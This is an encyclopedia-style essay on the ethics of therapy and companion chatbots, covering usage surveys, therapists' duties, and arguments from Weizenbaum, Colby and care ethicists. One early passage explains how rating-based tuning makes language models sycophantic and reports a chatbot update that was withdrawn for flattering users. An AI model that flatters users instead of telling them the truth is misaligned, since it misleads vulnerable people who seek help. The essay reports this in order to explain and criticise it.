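# The ethics of therapeutic conversational AI: machine care, dependence and responsibility

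## What therapeutic chatbots are, who uses them and what therapists owe their clients

Therapeutic conversational AI means any chatbot that people use for therapy or mental-health support, whether or not its maker built it for that purpose. As early as 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's sentences into questions. That same year, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues proposed a similar program as a treatment. The subject interested mainly specialists until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Millions of people now type their worries into software that nobody designed as a treatment. Philosophers, clinicians and lawyers disagree about whether such software can give care at all, when relying on it is harmful, and who should be held responsible for the harm.

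### Three kinds of chatbot

A purpose-built therapy chatbot delivers a psychological treatment, most often cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which uses structured exercises to address unhelpful thoughts and habits. Woebot and Wysa, the best-known early examples, ran on decision trees, in which the program chose among prewritten lines according to what the user typed. Shankar, Lim and Xu (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, describe these programs' benefits as modest and their dialogue as inflexible. Newer systems such as Therabot, from Dartmouth College, generate their replies with a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations and then tuned to respond helpfully.

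Makers often describe these apps in vague terms. Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, cite the promise to "help you manage your emotions and thoughts". People who download these apps usually have no clinician monitoring them, though some companies sell access to one as an extra. A chatbot designed for therapeutic use can still produce unsafe content. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took its chatbot Tessa offline after it gave weight-loss tips to users with eating disorders.

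Companies sell general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for any task and make no therapeutic claims for them, but people also use them for emotional support. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, stress that nobody has adequately tested these products for safety or effectiveness in that role. The company may set rules for how the model should respond to distress, but no therapist follows the conversation.

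A companion chatbot, such as Replika, acts as a friend or partner over time. The product is the relationship, so a user who comes back every day is using it as intended.

These kinds of chatbot overlap. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) list Replika with Woebot as a product that its maker markets for mental health, while Shankar and colleagues cite a finding that 60% of Replika users treated it as a substitute for a romantic relationship. Labels can also come from people outside the company. OpenAI lets users publish their own versions of its chatbot in an online store, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a 2024 analysis in which many of these versions promised emotional support. Such labels matter morally because they encourage what ethicists call the therapeutic misconception, a user's belief that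 a chatbot offers treatment or care that it does not.

### How a chatbot produces a comforting reply

Suppose a user types that her sister has not answered for two days and must be sick of her. The software joins this message to the earlier conversation and to company instructions that the user does not see. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. "That sounds painful" is a likely opening because people often respond to distress that way in the model's training text.

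A large language model (LLM) trained only to continue text does not reliably help anyone, so companies tune it. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Then they adjust the LLM until its replies earn higher scores. The formula has no term for whether a reply helps the user, so this method favors helpful replies only to the extent that raters prefer them.

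Training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter its user. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55 times in 100. The reward model then scores the more agreeable reply about 0.2 higher, and tuning pushes the LLM towards agreement in every conversation, including those where a friend would object. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too flattering and traced the fault partly to a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Companies can train against sycophancy by rewarding honest disagreement, so it is not a fixed property of LLMs.

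The pressure toward sycophancy is awkward in therapy because CBT largely consists of testing beliefs like the one about the sister. Sycophancy also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that 92% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but they caution that the rating may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice.

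### Who uses them

Two widely circulated figures for how many people use LLMs for their mental health need correcting: 24% of US adults and 49% of people with an ongoing mental-health condition.

The 24% figure comes from Stade and colleagues, in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*. They matched their sample to the population by age, sex and race, but they think it contained too many early adopters of technology. Their adjusted estimate is 13 to 17 million adults, or about 5 to 6% of all adults.

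The 49% figure comes from Rousmaniere and colleagues' *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), which surveyed 499 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. According to Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (2025), everyone in the sample reported a mental health condition and had already used an LLM, so people with a condition who had never used one were not counted. Retellings tend to omit this restriction. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, for example, gives the figure as the rate among people with existing mental-health challenges.

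Surveys that recruit people at random give lower numbers for adults. The main ones are the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026). Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* summarises a George Mason University survey that gives a much higher number.

| Survey | Sample | What counted as use | Share |
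|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever uses chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% (20% of chatbot users) |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Sought mental-health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12–21 in the US, November 2025 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
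| Stade and colleagues | US adults, matched by age, sex and race | Uses LLMs for mental health | 24% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, commercial online panel, October 2025 | Uses AI at least one day in a typical week "to discuss or deal with" mental-health concerns | 35% |
| Rousmaniere and colleagues | 499 US adults with a condition who already used LLMs, February 2025 | Uses LLMs for mental-health support | 49% |
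| Open Minds | 507 adults, December 2025 | Uses chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental-health needs | 54% |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys worded their questions differently. Looking up the symptoms of depression counts under KFF's question but probably not under Pew's. When KFF asked more narrowly about talking through personal concerns, as one would with a companion, the share fell to 9%, close to Pew's 10%.

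Wording cannot explain all of the difference, though. Ueda and colleagues found 35% using AI weekly, while KFF found that 28% of adults under 30, the age group that used it most, had done so at any time in the past year. In a single population, the weekly figure should be smaller. The most likely explanation is that Ueda and colleagues used a paid online survey panel, whose members probably use new software more than most people do. They themselves warn against reading their figure as a national rate. For US adults in early 2026, the best estimate is about one in ten for supportive conversation, and about one in six if looking things up counts. The shares at the end of 2026 are probably higher, since ChatGPT's reach among US adults grew from 34% to 44% in the year before Pew's survey.

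Use varies most with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts it at 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over. Use also varies with access to care. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Ueda and colleagues classed 5.5% of their respondents as heavy users, based on both days per week and time per day. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether distress leads people to chatbots or heavy use deepens distress.

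Most use of chatbots for mental-health support happens on products with no therapeutic purpose, and often in private. Among 276 members of the Belgian public who used chatbots for such support, Bernaerts and colleagues found that 87% used ChatGPT and only seven people used Replika. They also surveyed Belgian psychology students who used chatbots this way. Of the 42 who were seeing or had seen a therapist, 35 had not told the therapist. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of young users in the United States had told nobody.

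### What a therapist owes a client

Licensed therapists take on duties to their clients, who can complain to a licensing board if a therapist breaks them. The 2017 version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code is a fair guide to these duties, though details vary by profession and country.

- **Competence.** Therapists work only within the limits of their training and experience, and refer a client elsewhere when a problem lies outside them.
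- **Informed consent.** Early on, the therapist explains the nature and likely course of the treatment, the fees and the limits of confidentiality. If the method is still unproven, the client must hear that too, along with the risks and the alternatives.
- **Confidentiality.** What the client discloses stays private, with exceptions that the law defines. Common ones are the abuse of a child, a court order and serious danger to the client or someone else.
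- **Action in danger.** With a suicidal client, a therapist assesses the risk, agrees a safety plan and if necessary calls emergency services. Danger to others can create a duty as well. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did so. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.
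- **Boundaries.** The therapist avoids any second relationship, such as a business deal, that could cloud judgement or exploit the client. Sex with a current client is forbidden outright.
- **A planned ending.** Therapy stops when the client no longer needs it, is not benefiting or is coming to harm. The therapist prepares the client for the ending and suggests other help where appropriate.

Little of this carries over to chatbots by default. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues point out that professional codes do not bind the companies that sell chatbots, and that writers on the subject are unsure whether a chatbot should warn a threatened third party, or whether anyone should trace the user who made the threat. The planned ending fits especially badly, because a therapist works towards the client's leaving, while a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to want its users to stay.

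The therapeutic alliance underlies these duties. It consists of the agreement between client and therapist on the goals and tasks of treatment, and the bond between them. Researchers have applied the idea to software. Bernaerts and colleagues used a questionnaire in which the user rates six statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 6 and 42. The score records how the relationship feels to the user. Studies of human therapy often rely on the client's rating as well, but there a researcher can also ask the therapist. Whether a relationship lacks anything when there is no second party to ask is a philosophical question that no questionnaire can settle.

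### What ethicists have written about

Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues carried out a scoping review, which maps what a literature discusses without judging who is right. They searched seven databases in September 2024 and included 101 papers, 96 of them from 2018 or later. They counted a concern as a theme if more than two papers raised it, and found ten themes. The most common was privacy and confidentiality (62 papers), followed by safety and harm (52), justice (41), effectiveness (38), responsibility (31), empathy and humanness (29), transparency and trust (26), the risk that users mistake the software for a person (24), health workers' jobs (16) and autonomy (12).

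These counts show how much attention each theme receives, not how important it is. The reviewers discuss dependence under safety rather than under its own heading, mostly as a consequence of chatbots being available at all hours. Most authors want a human to be responsible for what a chatbot does, but they disagree about who. Although most people now encounter these chatbots outside clinical care, only ten of the papers dealt solely with that use, while 46 dealt solely with chatbots inside clinical care. Only about a tenth of the papers reported empirical research, and patients' own views were scarce.

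These writers disagree about whether a machine can give what therapy requires, when relying on one becomes harmful, and who is responsible when one causes harm. One view holds that care must come from a person, because only a person can understand a client's suffering and take on obligations to the client. Another holds that results and the user's informed choice should decide whether a chatbot's use is justified, so one that relieves suffering doesn't need an inner life. A third would allow machines into therapy only where a named person can explain what they do, accept blame for it and repair any harm.

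## The case that care must come from a person

### Weizenbaum and the DOCTOR script

Joseph Weizenbaum built the program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and ten years later he argued that nobody should use such a program as a therapist. ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated the method of the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose followers mostly reflect a client's words back instead of directing the conversation. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained in detail how the program worked so that readers would stop finding it magical.

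The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for dividing the sentence into pieces and rules for reusing some of them in a reply. For example, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, divided "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserted the third piece to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule worked with "envy" or "bore" in place of "hate", because the program did not use the word's meaning. When it found no keyword, it printed a remark that would fit any sentence or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

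In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time. The program replies, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". When she confirms that she is unhappy, it asks whether she thinks coming here will help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that every reply except the last responds only to the line just before it, so the reader supplies the continuity that makes the exchange read like a conversation. He had picked the therapist's role because people interpret what therapists say so generously. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

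Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he told this story as evidence of how well the program kept up its illusion. McCorduck (2020), in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, recalls a similar scene at Stanford, where the visiting Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov confided worries about his wife and children to Kenneth Colby's program while others looked on.

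By 1976, when Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, such scenes alarmed him. Ranisch and Meier (2026) report in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy* that he now described DOCTOR as a "parody" of therapy and warned that brief exposure to such a program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His evidence was anecdotal, and he never ran a sound test of ELIZA on patients, but his main objection did not depend on one. He had little doubt that engineers could build therapy chatbots, but he thought using them would be immoral because "there are some human functions for which computers ought not to be substituted".

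Later writers have defended similar conclusions on other grounds, arguing that empathy needs feeling, that care needs someone who can be held responsible for it, or that attention means something because it takes the giver effort. Two familiar cases can test these arguments. A self-help book comforts and instructs its reader although nobody is present. A licensed therapist sits with a client but is bored and thinking about something else. Most people would call the book harmless and say that the therapist is doing her job badly but is still a therapist, so an argument that implies otherwise is probably too strong.

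### Empathy and feeling

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that no advance in engineering will produce a machine that empathises with patients. They distinguish recognising what another person feels (cognitive empathy), feeling moved by it (emotional empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy). AI may become very good at recognition, they allow. But a good clinician also imagines how this particular situation feels to this particular patient, and her own emotional response steers the imagining. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

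1. Clinical empathy means imagining, under the guidance of one's own emotions, how a situation feels to the patient in it.
2. An AI system has no emotions to guide it, so it can only infer from rules and data what a patient probably feels.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot empathise.
4. People who are ill, frightened or grieving need empathy from those who care for them.
5. Therefore an AI system cannot give them the care they need.

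The second step of the argument draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People do not discover that they are sad by noticing that their heads are hanging, and they do not normally understand a friend's sadness by matching her expression to one of their own and inferring what she feels. On this view, machines can only infer what people feel, and inference is the wrong route to empathy.

They cite medical research for the fourth step. Patients tend to hint at their emotions, such as by saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and to disclose more once they sense that the doctor has noticed. Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow them when they trust the doctor, and that trust depends partly on whether the doctor seems truly worried. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised while discussing the diagnosis sought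 treatment and support groups more actively.

All of this research concerns what patients perceived in human doctors, so it cannot show that a good enough imitation would fail to have the same effects. Montemayor and colleagues reply that such an imitation would be manipulative, because it would trigger a patient's social responses when there was no person to respond to. They compare a machine with cognitive empathy alone to psychopathic patients, who can read other people well and feel no remorse. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* similarly calls an AI reply untruthful if it seems to share the user's emotion, however well it is worded. This is a different argument, because it implies only that the patient would get the benefit through deception, not that she would go without it.

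Deception is much less of a problem when users know they are typing to software, as ChatGPT users generally do. Montemayor and colleagues think a competent adult could acceptably use an AI system as a "smart journal" that gives feedback on her feelings, perhaps together with tools from CBT. They doubt that this would bring the benefits of human empathy, though they say researchers need to test it. They also object to calling it empathy, because a health system short of money could use the word to lower what patients expect from people. Their argument therefore does not rule out the most common kind of use, in which people know they are talking to software.

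The premise about emotion is also less firm than it first appears. Montemayor and colleagues deny that their argument rests on machines lacking *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience. In their reply to objections, they say that the person giving empathy needs no special inner feeling, only attention that follows the patient's emotional shifts and aims at helping. Yet earlier they describe empathising as an experience, something that happens to us. If directed attention is enough, whether machines have feelings mostly stops mattering, and they need to show instead that a machine's attention cannot aim at helping anyone. They say that a machine could help only by accident, which is hard to accept when an LLM's makers have tuned it to produce comforting replies. A narrower version of the claim is more plausible, because a reply that pleases raters may not help the user.

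The self-help book passes this test easily, since it does not pretend to resonate with its reader. The bored therapist is a harder case. When she murmurs that something sounds painful, she feels no more than DOCTOR did when it printed that it was sorry. A defender can rightly say that she is capable of empathy and may feel it next week, but her client gets nothing from that capacity today. One paper in the review by Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues credits clinicians with a "touch" that AI might lack, but also acknowledges that not every clinician has it.

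The best reply is that the argument sets the standard too high. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI systems can plausibly do. Weizenbaum made a deeper version of this point in 1967, before he turned against therapy by computer. He wrote that if understanding a sentence required having the same imagery in mind as the speaker, no human would understand any other. People understand one another well enough for some purpose, and how much understanding is enough depends on that purpose.

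Therapy may demand more than most purposes do. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts it with the work of an AI care assistant, which has to be useful, whereas people widely regard it as essential that a therapy patient feels truly cared for. Within therapy, someone doing an exercise for a fear of lifts needs less understanding from her helper than someone whose child has died. The reply therefore works well for structured treatments and less well for grief. How much users miss the feeling is a question for experiments.

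### Someone who can answer for the care

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, question whether a machine should soothe people at all. They point out that painful emotions are often justified and useful. Suppose a manager refuses a woman a promotion because of her sex. Her anger is justified, and it may move her to complain. A friend would decide whether to calm her or encourage her partly from knowing her character. A chatbot, they argue, cannot judge whether the anger is reasonable, and nobody can hold it accountable for getting this wrong. The objection about accountability has not weakened since 2022, but the one about judgement has, because a current LLM would probably tell her that she has every reason to be angry. Curry and Cercas Curry suggest that psychotherapy may be an exception, since validating a client's emotions can help the treatment, but a therapeutic purpose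 does not by itself make anyone accountable for the chatbot's mistakes.

Writers in care ethics, a moral theory that starts from relationships, vulnerability and the duty to meet another's needs, have made accountability central. Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, gives care three elements. The carer responds to the patient's needs as they change and attends to her as a particular person. There is also someone whom she can hold responsible for how her needs are interpreted and met, which Wagner calls answerability. The argument against replacing human carers then needs four steps:

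1. Caring for a vulnerable person includes taking responsibility for interpreting and meeting her needs.
2. Taking responsibility requires the ability to explain one's decisions, accept blame and repair harm.
3. A chatbot can print an explanation or an apology, but it cannot bear blame or make amends.
4. Therefore a person who has only a chatbot, with nobody behind it, is not receiving care, however much better she feels.

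Kimani (2026), in *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, describes a university student who is overwhelmed by anxiety at midnight and opens the university's chatbot. The reply is kind, and the student feels heard and manages to sleep. Kimani calls this relief "engineered comfort" and insists that it is real. Still, nobody has judged how serious the anxiety is, whether it is getting worse or what the student will need next week. Kimani uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, which combines attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness to what happens afterwards. The chatbot produces something like attentiveness, but no one has taken responsibility for the student.

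Kimani argues that being cared for means being in a relationship in which someone has recognised a need and accepted some responsibility for it, and not just enjoying the pleasant state that such a relationship can cause. This is a reply to the objection that nothing of value is missing if the student feels cared for and sleeps. Similarly, someone whose companions only pretend to like her lacks friends, even if she feels as befriended as anyone else.

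The argument from answerability also does not depend on knowing what a carer feels. No one can inspect even a human nurse's feelings, as Kimani observes, but people can usually find out who, if anyone, has taken responsibility for a patient.

In 2023, the ethicists Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel asked whether a therapy chatbot is a tool or an agent. Hartford and Stein (2024), in *The Machine Speaks*, cite them among writers who find conversations with chatbots deficient because therapy depends on joint attention and mutual recognition, which take two participants. In a later commentary, *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots*, Sedlakova describes an "ethical gap" in which therapy chatbots simulate therapeutic conversations, or even relationships, but cannot meet the ethical requirements that come with them. A chatbot can win a client's trust without taking on any of the duties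 a therapist would, such as keeping confidences and acting when someone is in danger.

Sedlakova recommends standards for how therapy chatbots interact and how humanlike they may seem, but does not conclude that they should disappear. She wants companies to stop promoting them as capable of therapeutic relationships until there is more evidence on long-term effects and someone has meaningfully addressed the gap. She therefore leaves open the possibility that people could close it.

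Answerability distinguishes the two test cases better than feeling does. The bored therapist pays too little attention to her client as a particular person, so her care is poor by Wagner's definition. But the client can demand an explanation from her or complain to a licensing board. Just and Elvevåg (2026) likewise argue in *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* that clinicians have to answer for their mistakes, whereas it is an open question who answers when a conversation with a chatbot harms someone.

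Nobody takes responsibility for the reader of a self-help book, and nobody supposes otherwise. Kimani makes a similar observation about older automated reassurance, such as the prewritten message that accompanies a laboratory result, whose comfort is "thin and obviously canned". A more important difference seems to be that people can tell a chatbot about their problems, which they cannot do with a book. The student at midnight may type that eating has become impossible. A nurse who was told this would be obliged to act, but when the student tells a chatbot, there may be no one with that obligation.

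The argument does not rule out machines in care. Wagner separates AI that assists a clinician, AI that stands between clinician and patient, and AI that replaces part of the clinician's work with the patient. He objects mainly to replacement. He gives the example of a hospital that sends discharged patients automated questions about pain and fever, followed by reassurance or a prompt to seek help. Such a system may catch warning signs, but on its own it gives the patient nobody who will notice what she leaves out. If a clinician reads her answers and can act on them, the fourth step of the argument no longer applies.

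But the clinician needs real control. Kimani warns about arrangements in which a nurse reviews decisions that an AI system has already made. Unless the nurse has the time, information and authority to intervene, she may take the blame for choices that the designers and the hospital made.

The best reply concerns people who have no carer to lose. No counsellor is available at midnight, so the student has no relationship of responsibility either way, and the chatbot at least helps the student sleep. Kimani largely accepts this, but she objects when the university treats the student's satisfaction as proof that it has provided support and stops counting unmet need as a problem. Wagner fears the same change on a larger scale, with institutions gradually coming to accept correct procedure as good care. These are predictions about how institutions behave, so evidence could support or weaken them.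 The fear would be much less convincing if universities and clinics that adopted chatbots kept hiring counsellors at the same rate as those that did not.

### What attention costs the giver

People often judge how much someone cares by how much effort they make. Hartford and Stein think that effort can create care in a relationship as well as reveal it. A husband who nurses his wife through a long illness shows how much he loves her, and may come to love her more by doing it. Gestures tend to lose their meaning when they no longer take effort. Remembering a friend's birthday meant more before Facebook began sending reminders, and a greeting that an account posts automatically means very little.

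One argument against therapy chatbots starts from the premise that attention shows someone she matters partly because the giver could have spent the effort elsewhere. A chatbot makes no effort, and its reply to one user takes nothing away from another, so its attention cannot show her that she matters. If therapy depends on showing her this, a chatbot cannot provide therapy. *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023) applies the idea to AI's own replies, linking what a response demands of the giver to whether it shows that the recipient has any unique importance.

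Hartford and Stein do not go that far. They worry about people who let machines speak for them, such as doctors who have AI write their compassionate messages to patients. They think that struggling to find words for someone in an awful situation is part of feeling compassion, and that a doctor who skips the struggle may not feel it. They say they can stay agnostic about therapy by chatbot, and they find the case for it compelling. A user may come to understand herself without another mind present, and human therapists regularly fail to help people reach that understanding.

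Their argument does apply to some of what users do with chatbots. If the user who fears that her sister is sick of her types out that fear, she is doing the work herself, and Hartford and Stein think she may gain self-knowledge from it. If she asks the chatbot to write an apology and sends it unread, she has put no effort into what her sister receives. The same criticism would apply to a therapist on a text-based service who pastes in an LLM's replies. It would arguably be more serious there than for an openly artificial chatbot, because the client takes the words as a sign of the therapist's attention.

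Effort gives strange results as a general standard for therapy. A bored therapist who forces herself to listen works harder than one who finds the client fascinating, yet few clients would prefer the bored therapist. Clients also pay for a therapist's attention, so they cannot take it as a free gift, but many still feel that the care is real. A self-help writer may have worked on a book for years without knowing that a particular reader exists. In each case effort is at most a sign of care, and it can mislead in either direction.

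*In praise of empathic AI* raises a stronger objection. Because empathy takes effort, people tire of it and tend to avoid it, especially towards strangers and members of other groups. If attention is worth having only when it takes effort, people whom others find hard to sympathise with will get the least of it. AI can express empathy without tiring and seems to be more impartial. But the article also warns that unlimited support could make its recipients self-centred. These points suggest that a chatbot's attention lacks one kind of meaning that a person's can have, which makes it worse in one respect but not useless. Someone who exhausts the people around her may find it easier to accept than a person's.

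### Weizenbaum's objection and Lem's reply

Weizenbaum's own argument does not depend on whether patients recover. As Ranisch and Meier quote him, he thought it wrong to substitute a computer for a human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding and love". *The Limits of Computation* connects his position to a broader theme of the 1976 book, that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions. His conclusion seems to require the further premise that people owe these things to one another and cannot use a machine to meet that obligation. Replacing a therapist would then be wrong even if the replacement cured the patient, much as sending a robot to a parent's deathbed would be wrong even if the parent died content.

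In 1980 the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published an essay that touched on the dispute. According to Ranisch and Meier, Lem accused Weizenbaum of confusing whether technology can replicate a human ability with whether it would be desirable to do so. They illustrate this with cars and aeroplanes, which people value for transport even though neither copies legs or wings. By analogy, a chatbot would not need to understand a patient as a person does, as long as the patient got better. Colby held much the same view.

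The charge seems unfair as an account of Weizenbaum's conclusion. He granted that therapy chatbots were feasible but still objected to them. As early as 1967, he had distinguished what machines can do from what they should be used for. He wrote then that anyone who says machines will never understand certain ideas can mean at most that those ideas relate to objectives the speaker considers inappropriate for machines.

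The charge does expose a weakness in his reasons, however. He believed that machines lacked respect, understanding and love. If a machine could have them, he would lose most of his ground for saying that it ought not to replace a therapist. His moral objection therefore depends on a claim about what machines cannot do, and doubts about whether therapy needs what machines lack apply to it too.

The comparison with aeroplanes has its own weakness because it assumes that therapy, like travel, has a goal separate from the means of reaching it. This is nearly true for a fear of flying, where the patient wants to be able to board a plane and may not care who or what helped. But for a widower who wants someone to know what his wife was like, having a listener is part of the goal. Lem's reply is therefore less convincing the more a client comes for company in trouble rather than relief from symptoms.

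The test cases create a dilemma for Weizenbaum. If machine therapy is wrong because it lacks respect and understanding, the bored therapist's sessions are wrong too. If using a machine is wrong whatever happens in the session, he has to explain why a cold human is better than a helpful program. The self-help book suggests another explanation. A book read at home replaces nobody, but if a clinic dismissed its therapists and handed out workbooks, its patients could reasonably complain. On this reading, the wrong is the decision to withdraw people from those who need them, whatever the quality of the conversation.

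Several later writers defend a similar version. Montemayor and colleagues fear losing the shared expectation that people who suffer should receive empathy from another human being. Just and Elvevåg want a right to human care, especially in situations likely to make people feel powerless, humiliated or anxious. They add that digital tools may hide a shortage of care instead of ending it. Chatbots work less well in languages with little training data, and older people and those with few digital skills often cannot use them. Some of the people with the least access to a therapist would therefore get a substitute that wasn't designed for them.

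Under this version, a health service should not replace its therapists with software. It gives no reason to condemn a woman on a six-month waiting list who talks to ChatGPT in the meantime, because her use of it displaces nobody. KFF found heavier use among uninsured adults, which suggests that many people are in roughly her position. Weizenbaum's stricter principle would forbid her use of the chatbot too. According to McCorduck, he held that people should listen to other people's troubles, and Colby answered that nobody was available to listen. To answer Colby, Weizenbaum would have to say who wrongs the woman when she feels better and no therapist was free to see her. He could say that she harms herself by settling for the chatbot and giving up the search for a person, but that is a claim about the effects of using it, and his principle was meant to hold without evidence about effects.

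## The case that results and the user's choice should decide

### Colby's program and the shortage of therapists

Kenneth Colby practised psychiatry before he took up computers, and he was thinking of patients in state hospitals, who, as McCorduck recalls, might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky. In 1966, *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy*, by Colby, Watt and Gilbert, announced a program that could "conduct psychotherapeutic dialogue". They imagined a computer system treating several hundred patients an hour. Therapists would help design and run it, so they would keep their jobs but no longer be limited to one patient at a time.

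Colby wrote that the need for mental health care "will always outstrip the manpower" that therapists can supply, so many people will go without. He therefore judged the device by whether talking to it can help someone with a mental disorder. If it can, he argued, refusing to build it leaves people in distress for the sake of a principle. Ranisch and Meier quote his later remark that programs need only "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods", which means they need not understand or feel anything.

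He dismissed Weizenbaum's moral objection as "pseudo-moralizing". When critics said that computers would dehumanise patients, he answered that herding thousands of them into hospitals already did. According to his obituary in the Los Angeles Times (2001), he called a good therapy program the "ultimate self-help book". He said that replacing a therapist with one was no worse than the old-fashioned analyst who hardly spoke except to announce that the hour was up. That comparison is not very persuasive, because it shows that some human therapy was poor, not that a program would be good.

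Colby's test also depends on what counts as helping. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, pointed out that lobotomy "cures" certain mental disorders too. A defender of Colby can accept this and consider more than symptoms, including whether the patient can work and still sees her friends. The test is then harder to pass, but it still depends on evidence.

### The care people can actually get

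Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum (2026), in *Against What Standard?*, make the argument in a form regulators could use. They say critics compare chatbots with a skilled clinician working in good conditions, whom most patients will never meet. They call this "idealized comparator bias". They also think people forgive mistakes in therapists that they would not forgive in software. Therapists reason inconsistently and have gaps in their knowledge, yet authorities license them without systematically tracking how their clients fare.

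Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum want regulators to ask whether a chatbot does more or less harm, on balance, than whatever the patient would otherwise get, which may be a place on a waiting list or nothing. By this standard, keeping a useful chatbot from people who have no other help harms them.

Mental health professionals are in short supply, though the size of the shortage varies by place. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) cites an average of one professional per 100,000 people in low-income regions, compared with 60 in high-income countries. If only one person in a hundred needed help, each professional in a low-income region would have 1,000 clients. In the UK, the median wait between referral and a second appointment is 45 days, but a tenth of patients wait 251 days or more.

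These figures show that the alternative to a chatbot depends on where the patient lives. Where there is one professional per 100,000 people, the alternative may be never seeing one. The typical British patient would wait about six weeks without help and then see a therapist. A fair trial in Britain would have to run past those six weeks, because a chatbot that led people to drop out of the queue could do more harm than one that only failed to help them while they waited.

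Waiting times also don't count people who never ask for help. Burley, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Automating Therapy*, list stigma and cost as barriers to care alongside the shortage of staff, so a chatbot might reach some people even where therapists are plentiful. They conclude that regulators should welcome chatbots into mental health care, provided that someone protects users' data and keeps checking how well the software performs.

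But they also suggest that chatbots can substitute for expensive clinicians "in some and perhaps all capacities", which the argument from access doesn't support. If a clinic could afford a therapist but buys software instead, the software has to be as good as the therapist, because the therapist was the patient's realistic alternative.

### What happens when people switch

Suppose that, of 1,000 people with depression, 300 would see a therapist and 700 would get no treatment. Suppose also that 50% of people improve with a therapist, 25% with a chatbot and 20% with no treatment. All of these numbers are invented.

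| Situation | With a therapist | With a chatbot | With nothing | Number who improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot exists | 300 | 0 | 700 | 290 |
| The chatbot reaches the untreated | 300 | 700 | 0 | 325 |
| 140 clients also leave their therapists | 160 | 840 | 0 | 290 |
| All 300 clients leave | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 250 |

When the chatbot reaches the other 700, 35 more people improve. But each client who leaves a therapist for the chatbot lowers her own chance of improving by 25 percentage points, so if 140 clients leave, the gain disappears. The same number of people then improve as before the chatbot existed, though some of them are different people.

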